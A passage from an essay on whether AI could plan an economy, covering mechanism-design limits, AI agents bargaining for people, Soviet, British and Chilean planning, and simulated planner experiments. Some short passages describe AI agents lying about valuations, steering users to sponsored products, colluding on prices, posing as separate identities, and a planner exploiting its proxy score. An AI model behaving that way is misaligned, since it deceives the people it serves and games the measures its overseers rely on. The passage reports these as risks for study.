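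The theorem doesn't apply if one of its conditions fails. Vickrey's auction avoids it by using payments. A lottery that picks a random person's favourite option also gives nobody a reason to lie, though the person picked may want something that everybody else hates. People's preferences may also be simpler than the theorem assumes. In the shared house where the middle voter's favourite temperature wins, somebody who wants it warmer than that gains nothing by exaggerating, because the middle favourite stays the same.

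Matching people to jobs is a more useful exception, since a nurse mostly cares about her own job. In David Gale and Lloyd Shapley's deferred acceptance algorithm, each nurse applies to her favourite clinic. Each clinic provisionally keeps the applicants it likes best, up to its number of posts, and rejects the rest, who apply to their next choice. This continues until no rejected nurse has anywhere left to apply. No nurse can gain by lying about her preferences, although a clinic sometimes can. The outcome is also stable, meaning that no nurse and clinic would both prefer each other to their assigned matches. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, think AI could make such methods much more common, because ranking thousands of jobs is exhausting and an AI could draw up the ranking from a conversation.

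Payments have limits of their own. Roger Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that private information can spoil even a sale between two people. Ana owns a machine that Ben might buy. Each knows what it is worth to them and has only a rough idea of what it is worth to the other. Their valuations are independent, and the possible ranges overlap, so a sale might or might not make sense. No mechanism can then do all of the following:

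- make honesty the best policy for both,
- leave both willing to take part,
- avoid needing money from outside,
- transfer the machine whenever Ben values it more than Ana does.

The size of this loss depends on the case. Suppose each valuation is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. The best possible mechanism allows a sale only when Ben's valuation is at least $25 above Ana's. This prevents some worthwhile sales, but only those with the least to gain, so on average the mechanism still captures 27/32 (about 84%) of the possible gain. An economy that lost the other 16% could easily be well organised, even though it would not be optimal.

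A planner has more options than a private broker because it can subsidise a trade or force people to take part. If the machine is worth $40 to Ana and $60 to Ben, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism charges Ben $40 and pays Ana $60, and taxpayers cover the other $20. If participation is compulsory, known mechanisms reach the efficient outcome without a subsidy, but some people end up worse off than if the planner had left them alone. Even without these measures, the efficiency loss shrinks quickly when many people buy and sell the same thing, because no single trader has much effect on the price.

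### Would a cleverer planner get round this?

These proofs assume nothing about the planner's intelligence. They compare what a person gets by being honest with what they would get by imitating somebody else. If two bakers send in the same figures and the planner has no other way to tell them apart, it has to treat them alike.

Even a superintelligent planner could not use cunning questions to reach an outcome that is out of reach of every honest mechanism, meaning one that gives people no reason to lie. Economists call this the revelation principle. Suppose that people answer a cunning questionnaire in whatever way suits them best. The planner could instead ask them for the truth and promise to fill in the questionnaire for them, exactly as they would have done. They would have no reason to lie, and the outcome would be the same.

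Making the information less private would help, and a superintelligence might be very good at that. It wouldn't need to know exactly what everything is worth to everyone. If it can tell from Ana's order book that her machine is worth less than $40 to her, and from Ben's that it is worth more than $60 to him, then a sale at $50 leaves both better off, and neither has to report a value. If it can see that the baker's oven stands idle every afternoon, she can't pretend to be working at full capacity. It would have more trouble finding out how much she would mind working those afternoons.

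People would lose privacy. Shahidi and colleagues warn that companies could use late-night browsing or vitamin purchases to guess that a woman is pregnant, and offer her a lower salary. She could look for another employer, but not if a single planner held everyone's records and decided who got which job.

People would also change what they do once they know the planner is watching. If the planner sends more flour to shops with empty shelves, a shopkeeper can leave some shelves empty. A baker can run her oven at half speed. Their behaviour becomes another kind of report, which they can falsify. This would probably happen less often than writing down a false number, because the shopkeeper loses sales, but when it does happen the city has less bread.

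Some of the changes might not be deliberate. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, cite evidence that people subtly adjust their behaviour to fit what others expect of them, and worry that AI systems could make people more uniform in this way. If a planner expected Ben to want little and treated him accordingly, he might start to behave as if he did, and the planner's data would then match its expectation.

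### Letting AI agents bargain instead

People could keep more of their secrets from the planner if AI agents bargained on their behalf. This idea goes back to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1960 that a farmer and a rancher whose cattle trample the farmer's crops might settle the matter themselves. Until then, according to Econlib's *Ronald H. Coase*, economists of almost every political persuasion had accepted Pigou's approach to such harms.

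Galiani gives a numerical example in *AI at Your Side*. Each steer sells for $300 and does $100 of damage to the farmer's property. The fourth steer costs $250 to raise and the fifth costs $300. If the rancher has to pay for the damage, he stops at three. If he doesn't, the fourth steer earns him $50, but the farmer would pay up to $100 to be rid of it, so any payment between $50 and $100 suits them both. The fifth earns him nothing, so he will give it up for less. The herd ends at three either way, but the farmer is richer if the rancher has to pay.

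This works if the law is clear about who has which right and if bargaining costs nothing. Coase knew that it usually costs a lot. *On Coasean Economics* (2014) quotes him calling the costless case a "stepping stone" towards studying the real one. *The Firm, the Market, and the Law* (Coase, 1988) lists costs that include finding out whom to deal with, telling them your terms, negotiating, drawing up a contract and checking that the other side keeps to it. One farmer and one rancher might manage all that, but a factory and the 10,000 people who breathe its smoke can't, so they end up with a regulator.

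Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, argues that AI agents could bargain for people. (He works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity.) Your agent would know that your child has asthma and would quote a high price to any diesel lorry using your street. The lorry's agent would instantly compare that price with the cost of a detour. If a neighbour in labour needed to reach the hospital, every agent on the route would charge her nothing. Krier thinks that negotiations which cost $10,000 in legal fees today might cost pennies.

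If he is right, many harms that are now too small or scattered to be worth a lawsuit would get a price, and no planner would have to estimate how much people minded them. This seems to be the best argument for AI agents over a central authority. The agents would bring new costs, and *The Agentic Economy* (2026) mentions model errors, failed protocols and gaps in auditing, but these could be much smaller than the old costs.

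People may still lie even when bargaining is easy. If the farmer doesn't know that the fourth steer earns the rancher only $50, the rancher's agent can say it earns $90. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem applies to this bargain as it does to Ana's machine, however fast or patiently the agents talk. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to withhold information whenever that gets their owners a better price.

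Agents could even make agreement harder. Hadfield and Koh note that people bargain better through somebody less desperate for a deal than they are, and that owners can give an AI agent almost any preferences. The farmer and the rancher can together gain $50 by giving up the fourth steer. If each tells his agent to accept no less than $40 of that gain, the agents can't reach a deal.

When a deal needs many people's agreement, any one of them can hold out for a huge payment. Krier proposes that homeowners facing a developer pool their agents. Each owner privately enters the least they would accept, and the software makes the developer a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. He says honesty would then be each owner's best strategy, because overstating their minimum could prevent the deal and wouldn't raise their own payment.

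Whether people tell the truth depends on how the software sets the payments. Suppose the developer would pay up to 100 for two houses, and Ana would accept 60 for hers and Ben 10 for his. A sale would create a gain of 30. If the software pays each owner what they ask for, Ben does better by asking for 30. If it pays them both the same amount, Ana's price brings the total to at least 120, which the developer won't pay. If the developer offers a fixed 100 in advance and each owner can accept half or refuse, neither gains by lying, but Ana refuses and the sale falls through. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that in a large class of such problems, the chance of a deal shrinks towards zero as the number of people with a veto grows, even when the deal would create a large gain. A city where 10,000 people each had a veto would still need some way to overrule people.

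Krier more or less accepts this, because he would also tax owners on the price they claim. At 2%, somebody who says her house is worth $10 million pays $200,000 a year. The tax would discourage bluffing, but an old woman who honestly can't imagine living anywhere else would have to pay it too.

### Rich people, better agents and cartels

Even perfect bargaining starts from what people already have. Krier says that deciding who holds a right at the start is "a constitutional choice, not a technicality", and that a poor farmer might sell a factory the right to pollute only because he needs cash now. For questions like the character of a neighbourhood, Krier would give everyone an equal vote instead of having them bargain, which brings back the problems with voting.

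Tomašev and colleagues would deal with inequality by giving every user the same amount of a special currency, which their agents would use to bid for shared resources such as computing power. Suppose two people's agents want the same holiday flat. The agent whose owner cares less gives way, gets paid in the currency and spends it later on something that matters more to its owner. The aim, which they take from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, is that nobody should prefer anybody else's purchases and leftover currency to their own.

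This is an attractive standard of fairness, but if Ana and Ben bid for their ten units with equal currency, they would get five each. Neither the adding-up rule nor the worst-off rule would choose that split. Equal currency also stays equal only if rich people can't buy more of it. Tomašev and colleagues want rules about exchanging it for ordinary money, partly so that a crash among fast-trading agents wouldn't spread to everyone else. They also suggest steering agents by paying them to work on goals such as stopping climate change. Somebody would still have to choose those goals, and Tomašev and colleagues want the choice to be democratic.

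Some people's agents would be better than others'. Tomašev and colleagues cite early tests in which more capable assistants negotiated better deals, and they expect agents to negotiate so often that small advantages would add up. Krier replies that a billionaire's phone is no better than yours, and he would give poor people vouchers for a decent agent. But agents would negotiate against each other, which phones don't do. Shahidi and colleagues note that an agent may perform better the more computing power it gets. If so, a landlord who can buy more computing power than his tenant would have an advantage when they negotiate the rent.

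It is also hard to tell whose interests an agent serves. A shopping agent may be steering you towards sponsored products, and MIT IDE's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* notes that you have no way to see whether it found the best offer. An agent's honest mistakes matter less if they are random, because they mostly cancel out in a large market. But Hadfield and Koh warn that if millions of people use the same biased model, prices stop reflecting what people want.

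People can also cheat by bidding under invented identities. *Beyond the Sum* (Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino, 2025) counts instant and perfect copying among the advantages of AI agents in markets, but copies can also pose as separate people. A workshop that entered the crane scheme under two names and claimed 12 under each would get its crane for free. Tomašev and colleagues propose requiring everyone to prove they are a unique human, for instance through an iris scan or by having other verified people vouch for them. So even a system without a planner may need a fair amount of information about everyone in it.

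Agents that work for real, separate people can still collude. Hadfield and Koh describe simulated markets in which pricing algorithms kept prices above the competitive level without being told to. One explanation is that the algorithms didn't experiment enough to discover that undercutting a rival would be profitable. A smarter agent might not make that mistake, but it would also be better at working out that a price war hurts all sellers.

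Krier likes the idea that 10,000 residents could form a coalition in a nanosecond and name their price to a polluter. Bakers could form one just as quickly to fix the price of bread. He leaves the state to enforce contracts and limit what agents may do, so a competition authority would have to break up the bakers' coalition and leave the residents' alone. To do that, it would need to know what the bread costs to make, and the bakers would have an incentive to exaggerate that cost.

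## The historical record: planned economies and planning inside firms

The Soviet Union planned its economy centrally from its first five-year plan in 1928 until the late 1980s. For decades its planners had no computers, and they depended on reports from factory managers who had reason to lie.

### How Soviet planners made a plan

Each year the party leadership chose its priorities, such as more steel or more tanks. The State Planning Committee, known as Gosplan, turned these into provisional output targets for the industrial ministries, and each ministry divided its targets among its plants. The plants replied with what they could make and which materials they would need. The ministries added up the replies and haggled with Gosplan.

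Gosplan then had to make the numbers fit together. For each important product it drew up a material balance, a sheet that listed where the product would come from and who would use it. The figures in this balance for steel are made up.

| Source of steel | Million tonnes | User of steel | Million tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steelworks | 90 | Machine builders | 60 |
| Stocks | 6 | Construction | 35 |
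| Imports | 4 | Railways | 20 |
| Total | 100 | Total | 115 |

This plan is 15 million tonnes of steel short. Gosplan could raise the steelworks' target, but the steelworks would then need more coal and more railway wagons, and building wagons takes steel. If officials kept correcting the targets, the numbers would eventually settle, as they did for the mine and the power station. But officials did the calculations by hand, for hundreds of products and later about two thousand, with the new year approaching. They usually stopped after a round or two and cut supplies to the users who mattered least to the leadership, often the makers of consumer goods. Or they told the machine builders to use less steel per machine, even if nobody knew how to do it.

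A plant that ran short of steel could not legally buy it from its neighbour. Managers therefore hoarded materials, swapped them unofficially and employed fixers to chase suppliers. In the next round of bargaining, they asked for more supplies than they needed and promised less output than they could produce, partly because planners raised a plant's target after it did well (the ratchet effect).

The Hungarian economist János Kornai blamed the chronic shortages in planned economies mainly on what he called soft budget constraints. If a plant lost money, the state covered the loss, so its manager had little reason to stop asking for steel. Doubling steel output would not have ended the shortage, because managers would have asked for more.

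Managers hoarded workers too. Nealy (2025), in *The Shchekino Method*, explains that a typical Soviet factory's wage money depended on how many people it employed, so it saved nothing by releasing workers it didn't need. In 1967 the government fixed the wage fund of a chemical works in the town of Shchekino for three years and let the works spend whatever it saved, partly on higher pay for people who took on extra duties. Within four years the works had released 1,039 of its 6,800 workers. Its director reported that productivity had more than tripled, though he had strong reason to exaggerate. About 15% of the workforce had apparently been unnecessary, and nobody at the works had a reason to say so until the rule changed.

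### What the plans achieved

Soviet steel output rose from about 4 million tonnes in 1928 to about 18 million in 1940. The economy as a whole grew more slowly. Harrison (2016), in *Foundations of the Soviet Command Economy, 1917 to 1941*, estimates that output per head was 50% higher in 1940 than in 1913, while the world average rose by about a third.

In *The rise and decline of the Soviet economy*, Allen attributes most of the growth in the 1930s to high investment in heavy industry and to soft budgets, which meant that factories didn't have to make a profit. The countryside had far more workers than it needed, and factories with soft budgets hired more of them than they would have if they had needed to make a profit. Once the spare workers ran out, soft budgets became harmful because factories went on hiring people who could have done something useful elsewhere.

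Growth was also fast after the Second World War, but Harrison's *Trends in Soviet Labour Productivity, 1928–1985* attributes this to recovery from the damage and finds no clear break in the productivity trend until the 1970s. Allen blames the later slowdown on disastrous investment decisions and the transfer of researchers to military work. He doesn't think plants failed to carry out their plans. If he is right, the planners mostly chose badly, and better planners might have kept the economy growing for longer.

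The blog Nintil reports a harsher estimate by the economist William Easterly. Between 1960 and 1989 the Soviet economy grew by 2.36% a year, about half the 4.7% he would expect from a country with its schooling, investment and starting income. But most of that period falls after 1970, when even Allen thinks the system had stopped working well, so the estimate is weak evidence about the earlier decades.

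Harrison (2017), in *The Soviet Economy, 1917-1991*, concludes that Russia was an average economy before and after the Soviet era. Its output per head rose more than fivefold between 1913 and 2008, but so did the world's. He thinks the Soviet economy succeeded at building national power and improved opportunities for many people, especially by educating women. The Soviet Union was also a harsh and unequal place to live.

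Soviet rulers wanted national power most, and by that measure the planners did fairly well. But the country failed the basic test of a well-organised society, above all in the famine of the early 1930s, when the state took grain from starving villages to feed the towns and pay for foreign machinery.

### Kantorovich's prices and Glushkov's network

The Soviet Union had some of the world's best mathematicians working on planning. Leonid Kantorovich developed linear programming in 1939 after a plywood trust asked him how to divide work among its machines. By 1942 he had written a book that proposed using shadow prices to plan the whole economy, but he couldn't publish it until 1959. A price that rose with scarcity seemed to orthodox economists to contradict Marx's theory that labour creates value. Kantorovich won a Nobel prize in 1975. Soviet planners used his methods on particular problems,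 such as transport, but never let shadow prices guide the whole plan.

In 1942 this would have been impossible anyway, because there were no computers to do the arithmetic. When computers arrived, Soviet journalists attacked cybernetics, the new science of control and communication, as a capitalist pseudo-science. This changed quickly after Stalin's death, as Gerovitch (2015) recounts in *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union*. By 1961 the Communist Party's programme treated cybernetics as crucial to building communism. A year later an adviser to President Kennedy warned that self-teaching computers might control whole Soviet industries by 1970.

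Anatoly Kitov, a colonel who specialised in military computing, drew up the first plan for a national network. He wanted the army's computer centres to work on economic problems in peacetime, but the army disliked the idea of sharing them, according to Gerovitch's *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union*. Viktor Glushkov then designed something much bigger, known by its Russian initials as OGAS. According to the New East Digital Archive, some 20,000 mainframes at major production sites would send data through hundreds of regional centres to a central processor. Glushkov expected OGAS to cost at least 100 billion roubles and to save five times as much over its first fifteen years, according to P2P Foundation's *OGAS*.

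The Politburo, the party's top committee, held the decisive meeting on 1 October 1970. The country's two most powerful men, Brezhnev and Kosygin, were both absent, according to *How Not to Network a Nation* (Yee, 2017), a review of Benjamin Peters' history of the project. In Peters' words, the Politburo "neither fully rejected nor approved" the plan. The Central Statistical Administration would have run the network, and P2P Foundation reports that the finance minister saw this as a threat to his own ministry. The party later endorsed only local computer systems.

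Each ministry then built its own system, incompatible with the others, and used it to protect its power. Gerovitch reports that the number of documents circulating in the economy rose from about 4 billion a year in the early 1970s to 800 billion by the mid-1980s, or 3,000 for every citizen. That figure is hard to believe, but even a tenth of it would have been more than anybody could read. A manager who wanted to make an ordinary flat iron needed more than 60 signatures. Much of the information was also wrong, because junior officials exaggerated their results.

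Historians disagree about why the network failed. Cosmos Institute emphasises its cost. Yee thinks Glushkov made the project too big by tying it to rebuilding the entire economy, and that the United States had a crucial advantage in already having plenty of spare computers and telephone links. Peters blames rivalry between officials, and seems to think the project could have succeeded without it. Graham (2017), in *How Not to Network a Nation*, another review of Peters' book, replies that such rivalry was part of the system; people who cannot compete for money compete for prestige and influence, and a planned economy needs them to cooperate far more than a market does.

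The shortage of computers and telephone lines was a technical obstacle, and so was much of the cost. But when the ministries got computers in the 1970s, they still kept their data to themselves, so hardware can't be the whole explanation. Secrecy also made cooperation harder. *Secret Leviathan* describes government departments as hiding information from each other as closely as the state hid it from the public. Treml explains in *Western Analysis and the Soviet Policymaking Process* that economists could cite only statistics the authorities had published or approved, however distorted they were.

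A superintelligence wouldn't need 20,000 mainframes, and it could probably make the ministries' systems compatible within hours, but the ministries would still have to give it access. The finance minister would have had even more reason to resist it than he had to resist Glushkov, because it could have replaced his whole ministry.

### Britain at war

Britain planned much of its economy during the Second World War, and did it rather well. Nearly everybody agreed on the government's few goals, which were to win the war and keep people fed. Most firms stayed private, but ministries placed the orders, licensed scarce materials such as steel and timber, and could direct people to jobs. When labour became the main constraint, the War Cabinet used what it called a manpower budget to divide workers between the armed forces and different industries.

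Food rationing began in January 1940 with fixed amounts of bacon, butter and sugar. This method didn't suit tinned food, because there wasn't enough of any one kind to give everybody a useful share. So from December 1941 everyone also got an equal number of points to spend on whichever tins they liked, and each tin had a price in points as well as money. If a food was running out, the Ministry of Food raised its points price, and if tins stayed on the shelves, it lowered the price. Dapprich and Greenwood's planner would adjust its token prices in much the same way. The ministry did this with clerks and paper coupons, although only for a limited range of goods.

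The planners also had help that a permanent planned economy wouldn't have. They inherited prices, firms and experienced managers from a market economy, and the United States sent food and weapons. People put up with the controls partly because they expected them to end.

Many of Britain's controls outlasted the war by years. The government didn't ration bread during the war, but rationed it from July 1946 until July 1948. It stopped rationing sweets in April 1949, but demand exceeded supply, and it rationed them again in August. Meat rationing ended last, in July 1954, nearly three years after voters had returned a Conservative government that promised fewer controls. The United States dropped most of its price controls during 1946, a year in which prices rose by about 18%.

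Planning is harder in peacetime because people want houses, exports, holidays and stockings, and they disagree about which should come first. That probably helps explain why the British lost patience with controls. But the country was also short of dollars, and harvests abroad were poor, so even a government with one clear goal would have struggled to fill the shops.

### Chile's telex machines

In 1970 Chileans elected a socialist president, Salvador Allende, who quickly brought the country's biggest mines and dozens of its most important industries under state control. Medina describes in *Project Cybersyn* how a young official, Fernando Flores, invited the British management theorist Stafford Beer to help the government manage them.

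They had access to only one mainframe computer, but they found 400 unused telex machines in storage, which could send typed messages over existing communication lines. They planned for every state factory to report a few production figures each day. Software on the mainframe would compare each figure with its normal range and assess whether a bad one was a blip or the start of a trend, so that officials could concentrate on the factories that needed help. Officials would see the results and make decisions in a futuristic operations room. The team also worked on a simulator for testing economic policies.

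Before most of this was ready, thousands of lorry owners went on strike in October 1972, hoping to bring the economy to a halt. The government used the telex network to find out which lorries were available and which roads were open, and to direct fuel and raw materials to where people needed them most. Beer estimated that the network carried 2,000 messages a day. Medina thinks it helped the government survive.

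This success came from people typing messages to other people, who decided what to do. The forecasting software had little to do with it. The network helped with coordination in an emergency, when the aim was simply to keep essential goods moving. It couldn't reduce inflation, raise the price of copper or get foreign banks to lend. During another strike in August 1973, the month before the army overthrew Allende, the government could still use it to locate lorries, but not to stop people from attacking them.

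Flores and Beer drew opposite lessons from the 1972 strike. Flores decided that the system could never solve problems as large as Chile's. Beer wanted to extend it to distribution and consumption, and to put workers in charge of it. He argued that nobody was better qualified to model a factory than somebody who had spent his life working there, which is close to Hayek's view of local knowledge.

Outsiders disagree just as much about Cybersyn. Allende's opponents called it a form of surveillance, and the libertarian magazine Reason describes it as a way for powerful men to decide about production, labour and transport. Radical Philosophy's *Transitional programme* treats it as an attempt at democratic socialist planning. Both readings fit the design, because daily figures from a factory could help its workers run it or help a minister watch them. The government never completed the system (Medina,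 2011, *Cybernetic Revolutionaries*), so we can't tell which use would have prevailed.

### Cookies and supermarkets

Large firms have also planned, and still do. In a retail chain, headquarters decides what stock each shop gets, instead of having the shops bid against each other for it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give two examples in which computers took over many of those decisions.

In the 1980s the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies had a system that turned live forecasts of customer traffic into instructions for each shop's manager. The instructions covered when to mix dough and bake, which cookies to promote, whether to call in extra staff, and when to hand out free samples. The co-founder, Debbi Fields, said that a manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan".

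Walmart did something similar on a far larger scale. In 1987 it began linking its shops to headquarters by satellite so that managers there could see each product's sales as they happened. By 1991 it had a system that automatically generated restocking orders for each shop and shared the sales data with suppliers. Central managers, not shop managers, decided what each shop would sell and in what quantity.

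Some writers on the left argue that such firms have already built the tools for a socialist economy. They say that if Walmart can move an enormous range of goods around a continent by plan, the old claim that planning fails at a large scale must be wrong. They can also point to Sears, a rival retailer whose owner split it into dozens of units that competed for money and attention. Sears went bankrupt in 2018, although it had many other problems.

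Defenders of markets reply that Walmart, unlike the planner of a whole economy, can use prices set outside the firm. It knows what a supplier charges for a tin of beans and what a nearby shop sells it for, so it can tell whether stocking beans is worthwhile.

This reply is right about choosing what to stock, but less convincing about restocking. If a shop sells 40 tins of beans on Monday, headquarters can send 40 more without knowing their price. A planner could therefore copy Walmart's restocking fairly directly, and keeping shelves full is a large part of what makes a city well organised. Deciding whether to use the shelf space, or the farmland, for beans at all requires judging what else people could have had instead.

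Firms can also fail. Cosmos Institute points out that an entrepreneur who bets wrong loses his own capital, whereas a society that dismantles its prices can't undo the decision. Mrs. Fields had a system that scheduled its shops' baking well, but the company expanded too fast, closed dozens of shops in 1988 and handed most of its ownership to its lenders in 1993. Its customers bought their cookies elsewhere, but Soviet shoppers had no alternative to Gosplan.

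Walmart is famous because it survived decades of competition that put other chains out of business, and many of those chains planned too. Its success shows that good planning is possible at that scale, but not that a planner picked in advance would be good at it. Walmart also has no duty to feed people who can't pay.

### Would a superintelligence have done better?

Most of the countries that tried full central planning were poor dictatorships, and several were recovering from war, so we can't blame planning for everything that went wrong in them. Germany offers a better comparison, because its two halves shared a language, a history and a similar standard of living before 1945. By 1990 an East German worker produced less than half as much as a West German one. Poverty at the start can't explain that gap. But East Germany was also a dictatorship and had paid heavy reparations to the Soviet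 Union, so even here we can't isolate the effect of planning. No country has combined full central planning with a stable democracy for long enough to let us separate the effects of planning from those of dictatorship.

It is more useful to ask of each failure whether a far more intelligent planner would have avoided it. A superintelligence would have properly matched steel supply to planned uses, and it might have avoided the investment mistakes that Allen blames for the slowdown. Whether it would have found the 1,039 spare workers at Shchekino depends on how closely it could watch them, since the managers had reason not to report them. Greater intelligence would not have prevented the famine if the planner still served Stalin's aims.

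The successes are easier to apply to superintelligence. In wartime Britain, clerks kept the country fed using paper coupons, and Walmart kept its shelves stocked using 1991 computers. A superintelligence with the same information and the same cooperation from the public should be able to do at least as much. Neither example is evidence that it could find the best possible society, because the Ministry of Food wasn't looking for the best possible diet and Walmart's managers were trying to make money.

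## Experiments: simulated economies and games with human players

We can't observe the same country under central planning and under a market at the same time. A simulation can run the same economy both ways and repeat the comparison in as many economies as researchers want. But the people who write the simulation also decide what the firms can do and what counts as success.

### A planner that beat two markets

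*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compares a planner with two kinds of market in simulated economies. Each economy has 140 firms and 150 sectors, which use one another's products. The planner has demand data with an error of about 3%. It uses Leontief's equation to calculate how much each sector has to produce, then gives priority to essential goods. In the ordinary market, each firm belongs to one sector and produces more when it expects a bigger margin. Over ten rounds, prices rise where there are shortages and fall where there are gluts. The augmented market has steadier prices and gets extra supply from outside the firms equal to 22% of demand, compared with 10% in the ordinary market.

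Another part of the program scores the results by adding up eleven kinds of loss, such as unmet demand, inequality, pollution and violations of people's rights. Since people disagree about how much each loss matters, the program repeats the sum with many random sets of weights. The table shows the average loss, so lower is better.

| Economies | Planner | Market | Augmented market |
|---|---|---|---|
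| Ten training economies | 0.1018 | 0.3072 | 0.2679 |
| Five test economies | 0.1100 | 0.3127 | 0.2697 |
| 100 extra economies | 0.1332 | 0.3326 | 0.2870 |

The planner beat both markets in every economy, and no set of weights made it lose to the augmented market. In a simulated fuel crisis, it left about 8% of demand for essential goods unmet, compared with 78% for the ordinary market. A program that searched for conditions in which the planner would lose found none, although the search ran for only 18 steps in each of five cases.

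Fernández Salguero doesn't think this shows that planning is better, and much of the paper explains why. Only the planner uses the production matrix, the table of what each sector needs from the others. The market's firms never buy inputs. This helps them in one way, since a bakery can bake without flour, but it also stops them from responding to a bottleneck further up the supply chain. The program also assigns firms to sectors at random. In a representative economy, 61 of the 150 sectors (40.7%) have no firm, and no firm can move into them, whereas a real town without a baker would probably attract one.

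The scoring favours the planner too. The program fixes the planner's rights violations at zero, whatever the planner does. The planner also has a rule that raises the supply of essential goods towards 94% of demand where capacity allows. The market has no such rule, although real market economies have emergency reserves and sometimes rationing. The program gives extra weight to unmet essential demand and rights violations, so the random weights are less of a safeguard than they seem.

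A separate run of the basic calculation for 2,600 sectors took less than a hundredth of a second, which confirms that the arithmetic is easy. The simulated contest mostly compares a planner that protects essential goods with a market that doesn't. Fernández Salguero proposes giving both sides the same technology, letting firms enter empty sectors, and having outsiders design the test economies after the planner and the market are final. He expects that the planner would then win less often.

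### Cold air for a hundred offices

That planner differed from the markets in both its method and the information it had, so we can't tell from the result which difference mattered. Ygge and Akkermans (2011), in *Decentralized Markets versus Central Control*, separated the two in a much simpler setting, a simulated office building in which 100 offices draw cold air from one pipe. (The experiment is older than that date suggests, since they ran it on Windows 95.) With plenty of air, ordinary thermostats kept an office within 0.06°C of its target temperature. When air was short, offices near the start of the pipe drew all they needed and those at the end got too hot. The score measured how much the offices' distances from their targets varied.

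Huberman and Clearwater had reported that a market in which offices bid for cold air did much better than thermostats. Ygge and Akkermans got the same result, with differences between offices at least ten times smaller. They then made the bids independent of how much money an office had, and next fixed the bid prices, but neither change affected the result much. Finally, they removed the auction, so that each office took or gave up the amount it would have bid for, and the score became about ten times better.

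The market beat the thermostats because its bidders had access to the building's average temperature. When Ygge and Akkermans gave ordinary controllers the same average, the controllers did about ten times better than the original market.

They then designed a market in which no office needs information about the others. Suppose three offices request changes of +5, +2 and –1 units in their supply of cold air, but the total supply is fixed, so the changes must add up to zero. A central controller can subtract the average request, 2, from each one, which gives the offices +3, 0 and –3. In the market, each office sends an auctioneer its request at every possible price. If each unit of price reduces every request by one unit, the changes add up to zero at a price of 2, and the offices again get +3, 0 and –3. This price equals the average request, and the auctioneer can find it without collecting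 the offices' temperatures.

Ygge and Akkermans proved that the two methods give the same result in general, as long as no office reaches the limit of what its valve can do. In this building, a market with local knowledge is therefore exactly as good as a central controller with all the knowledge. This supports Hayek's account of prices, but it also supports the case for a planner with enough sensors. However, the offices are programs that report honestly and never try to push the price down, and we can't assume that human traders would behave the same way.

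The score also had a loophole because it measured only the differences between offices. A building in which every office was ten degrees too hot could get a perfect score. The version without an auction benefited from this, because cool offices gave up more air than hot offices took. The score was a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people value, in this case comfort. Ygge and Akkermans noticed the problem because they knew what a comfortable office is like, and they made their later versions use all the available air. A similar gap in a score for a whole society would be much harder to see, and a more capable planner would be more likely to find and exploit it.

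### Taxes that a program learned

Unlike those two experiments, the AI Economist, from the software company Salesforce, involved a planner that learns. It is the best-known early experiment of this kind. Its planner sets taxes, and both the planner and the simulated taxpayers improve through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually does more of whatever earns it a higher score.

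*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) describes a version in which four or ten simulated people gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for coins. They want money, dislike work, and differ in how much they earn from building a house. At the start of each of ten years, the planner sets a tax rate for every income bracket, and shares out the revenue equally. The project's first paper, also called *The AI Economist* (2020), explains that everybody faces the same rates and that the planner sees all public information, such as people's incomes and belongings. It can't see their skill, which is the main thing it would need for the lump-sum transfers in the second welfare theorem.

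Zheng and colleagues compared the learned taxes with no tax at all, with a version of the US federal income tax, and with a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. The formula calculates the best rates from the spread of incomes and how strongly earnings respond to tax. In a simple economy where everybody makes one decision, the learned taxes matched the formula. In the house-building economy, they did better by the following amounts.

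| Objective | 4 people | 10 people |
|---|---|---|
| Average wellbeing, with more weight on low earners | 8% | 2% |
| Equality multiplied by productivity | 12% | 8.6% |

The formula did worse because it treats each person's response to tax separately. In the simulation, when the tax rate on high incomes rose, the best builder bought less wood and stone. The people who gathered these materials then earned less, although their incomes were far too low for that rate to apply. A standard estimate from the simulated tax records put people's responsiveness to tax at about 0.87, but the formula worked best with a value of about 3. So an economist with perfect records of this economy could still have set the wrong taxes. The simulated people also learned to avoid tax by earning a lot in some years and little in others, but the planner still did well because it had been trained on people who did this.

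With four people, the highest learned tax rates fell on incomes between 39 and 160 coins, with lower rates above and below that range. In other versions, the rates depended on which people lived in the half of the map with more resources. Zheng and colleagues say they can't give an intuitive explanation of these rates, which would make them hard to explain to taxpayers.

They call their first objective utilitarian, but it weights each person's wellbeing by the inverse of their income, so somebody who earns ten times as much counts a tenth as much. Saez's taxes always beat the US taxes on this objective, but often lost to them on the second. In simulations with ten people, the taxes the planner learned also depended on its objective. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly notes that the AI Economist's advantage depends on the social welfare function, and on people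 not responding in ways the simulation leaves out. The simulated taxpayers couldn't emigrate, hide income or vote out the government, as real ones can.

Zheng and colleagues say their results are not ready for use in real policy. Their planner beat a textbook formula by between 2% and 12% in a simulated village of ten or fewer, which is a modest gain given that it had far more practice than any finance ministry will get. The result does show that a program can find a better policy than the formula without anyone teaching it economics.

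### A rule that won votes

In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues at DeepMind trained an AI to win votes instead of choosing a social welfare function themselves. Real people played an investment game for money in groups of four. In each round, one player got 10 coins and the others got the same number or fewer. Everybody decided how many coins to put into a shared fund, which grew by 60%, and a rule then divided the fund among the players.

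Suppose the rich player puts in 5 of 10 coins, and three poor players each put in both of their coins. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6. The table shows what the players would receive under three standard rules.

| Rule | Rich player gets | Each poor player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| In proportion to coins put in | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's own coins put in | 2.5 | 5.0 |

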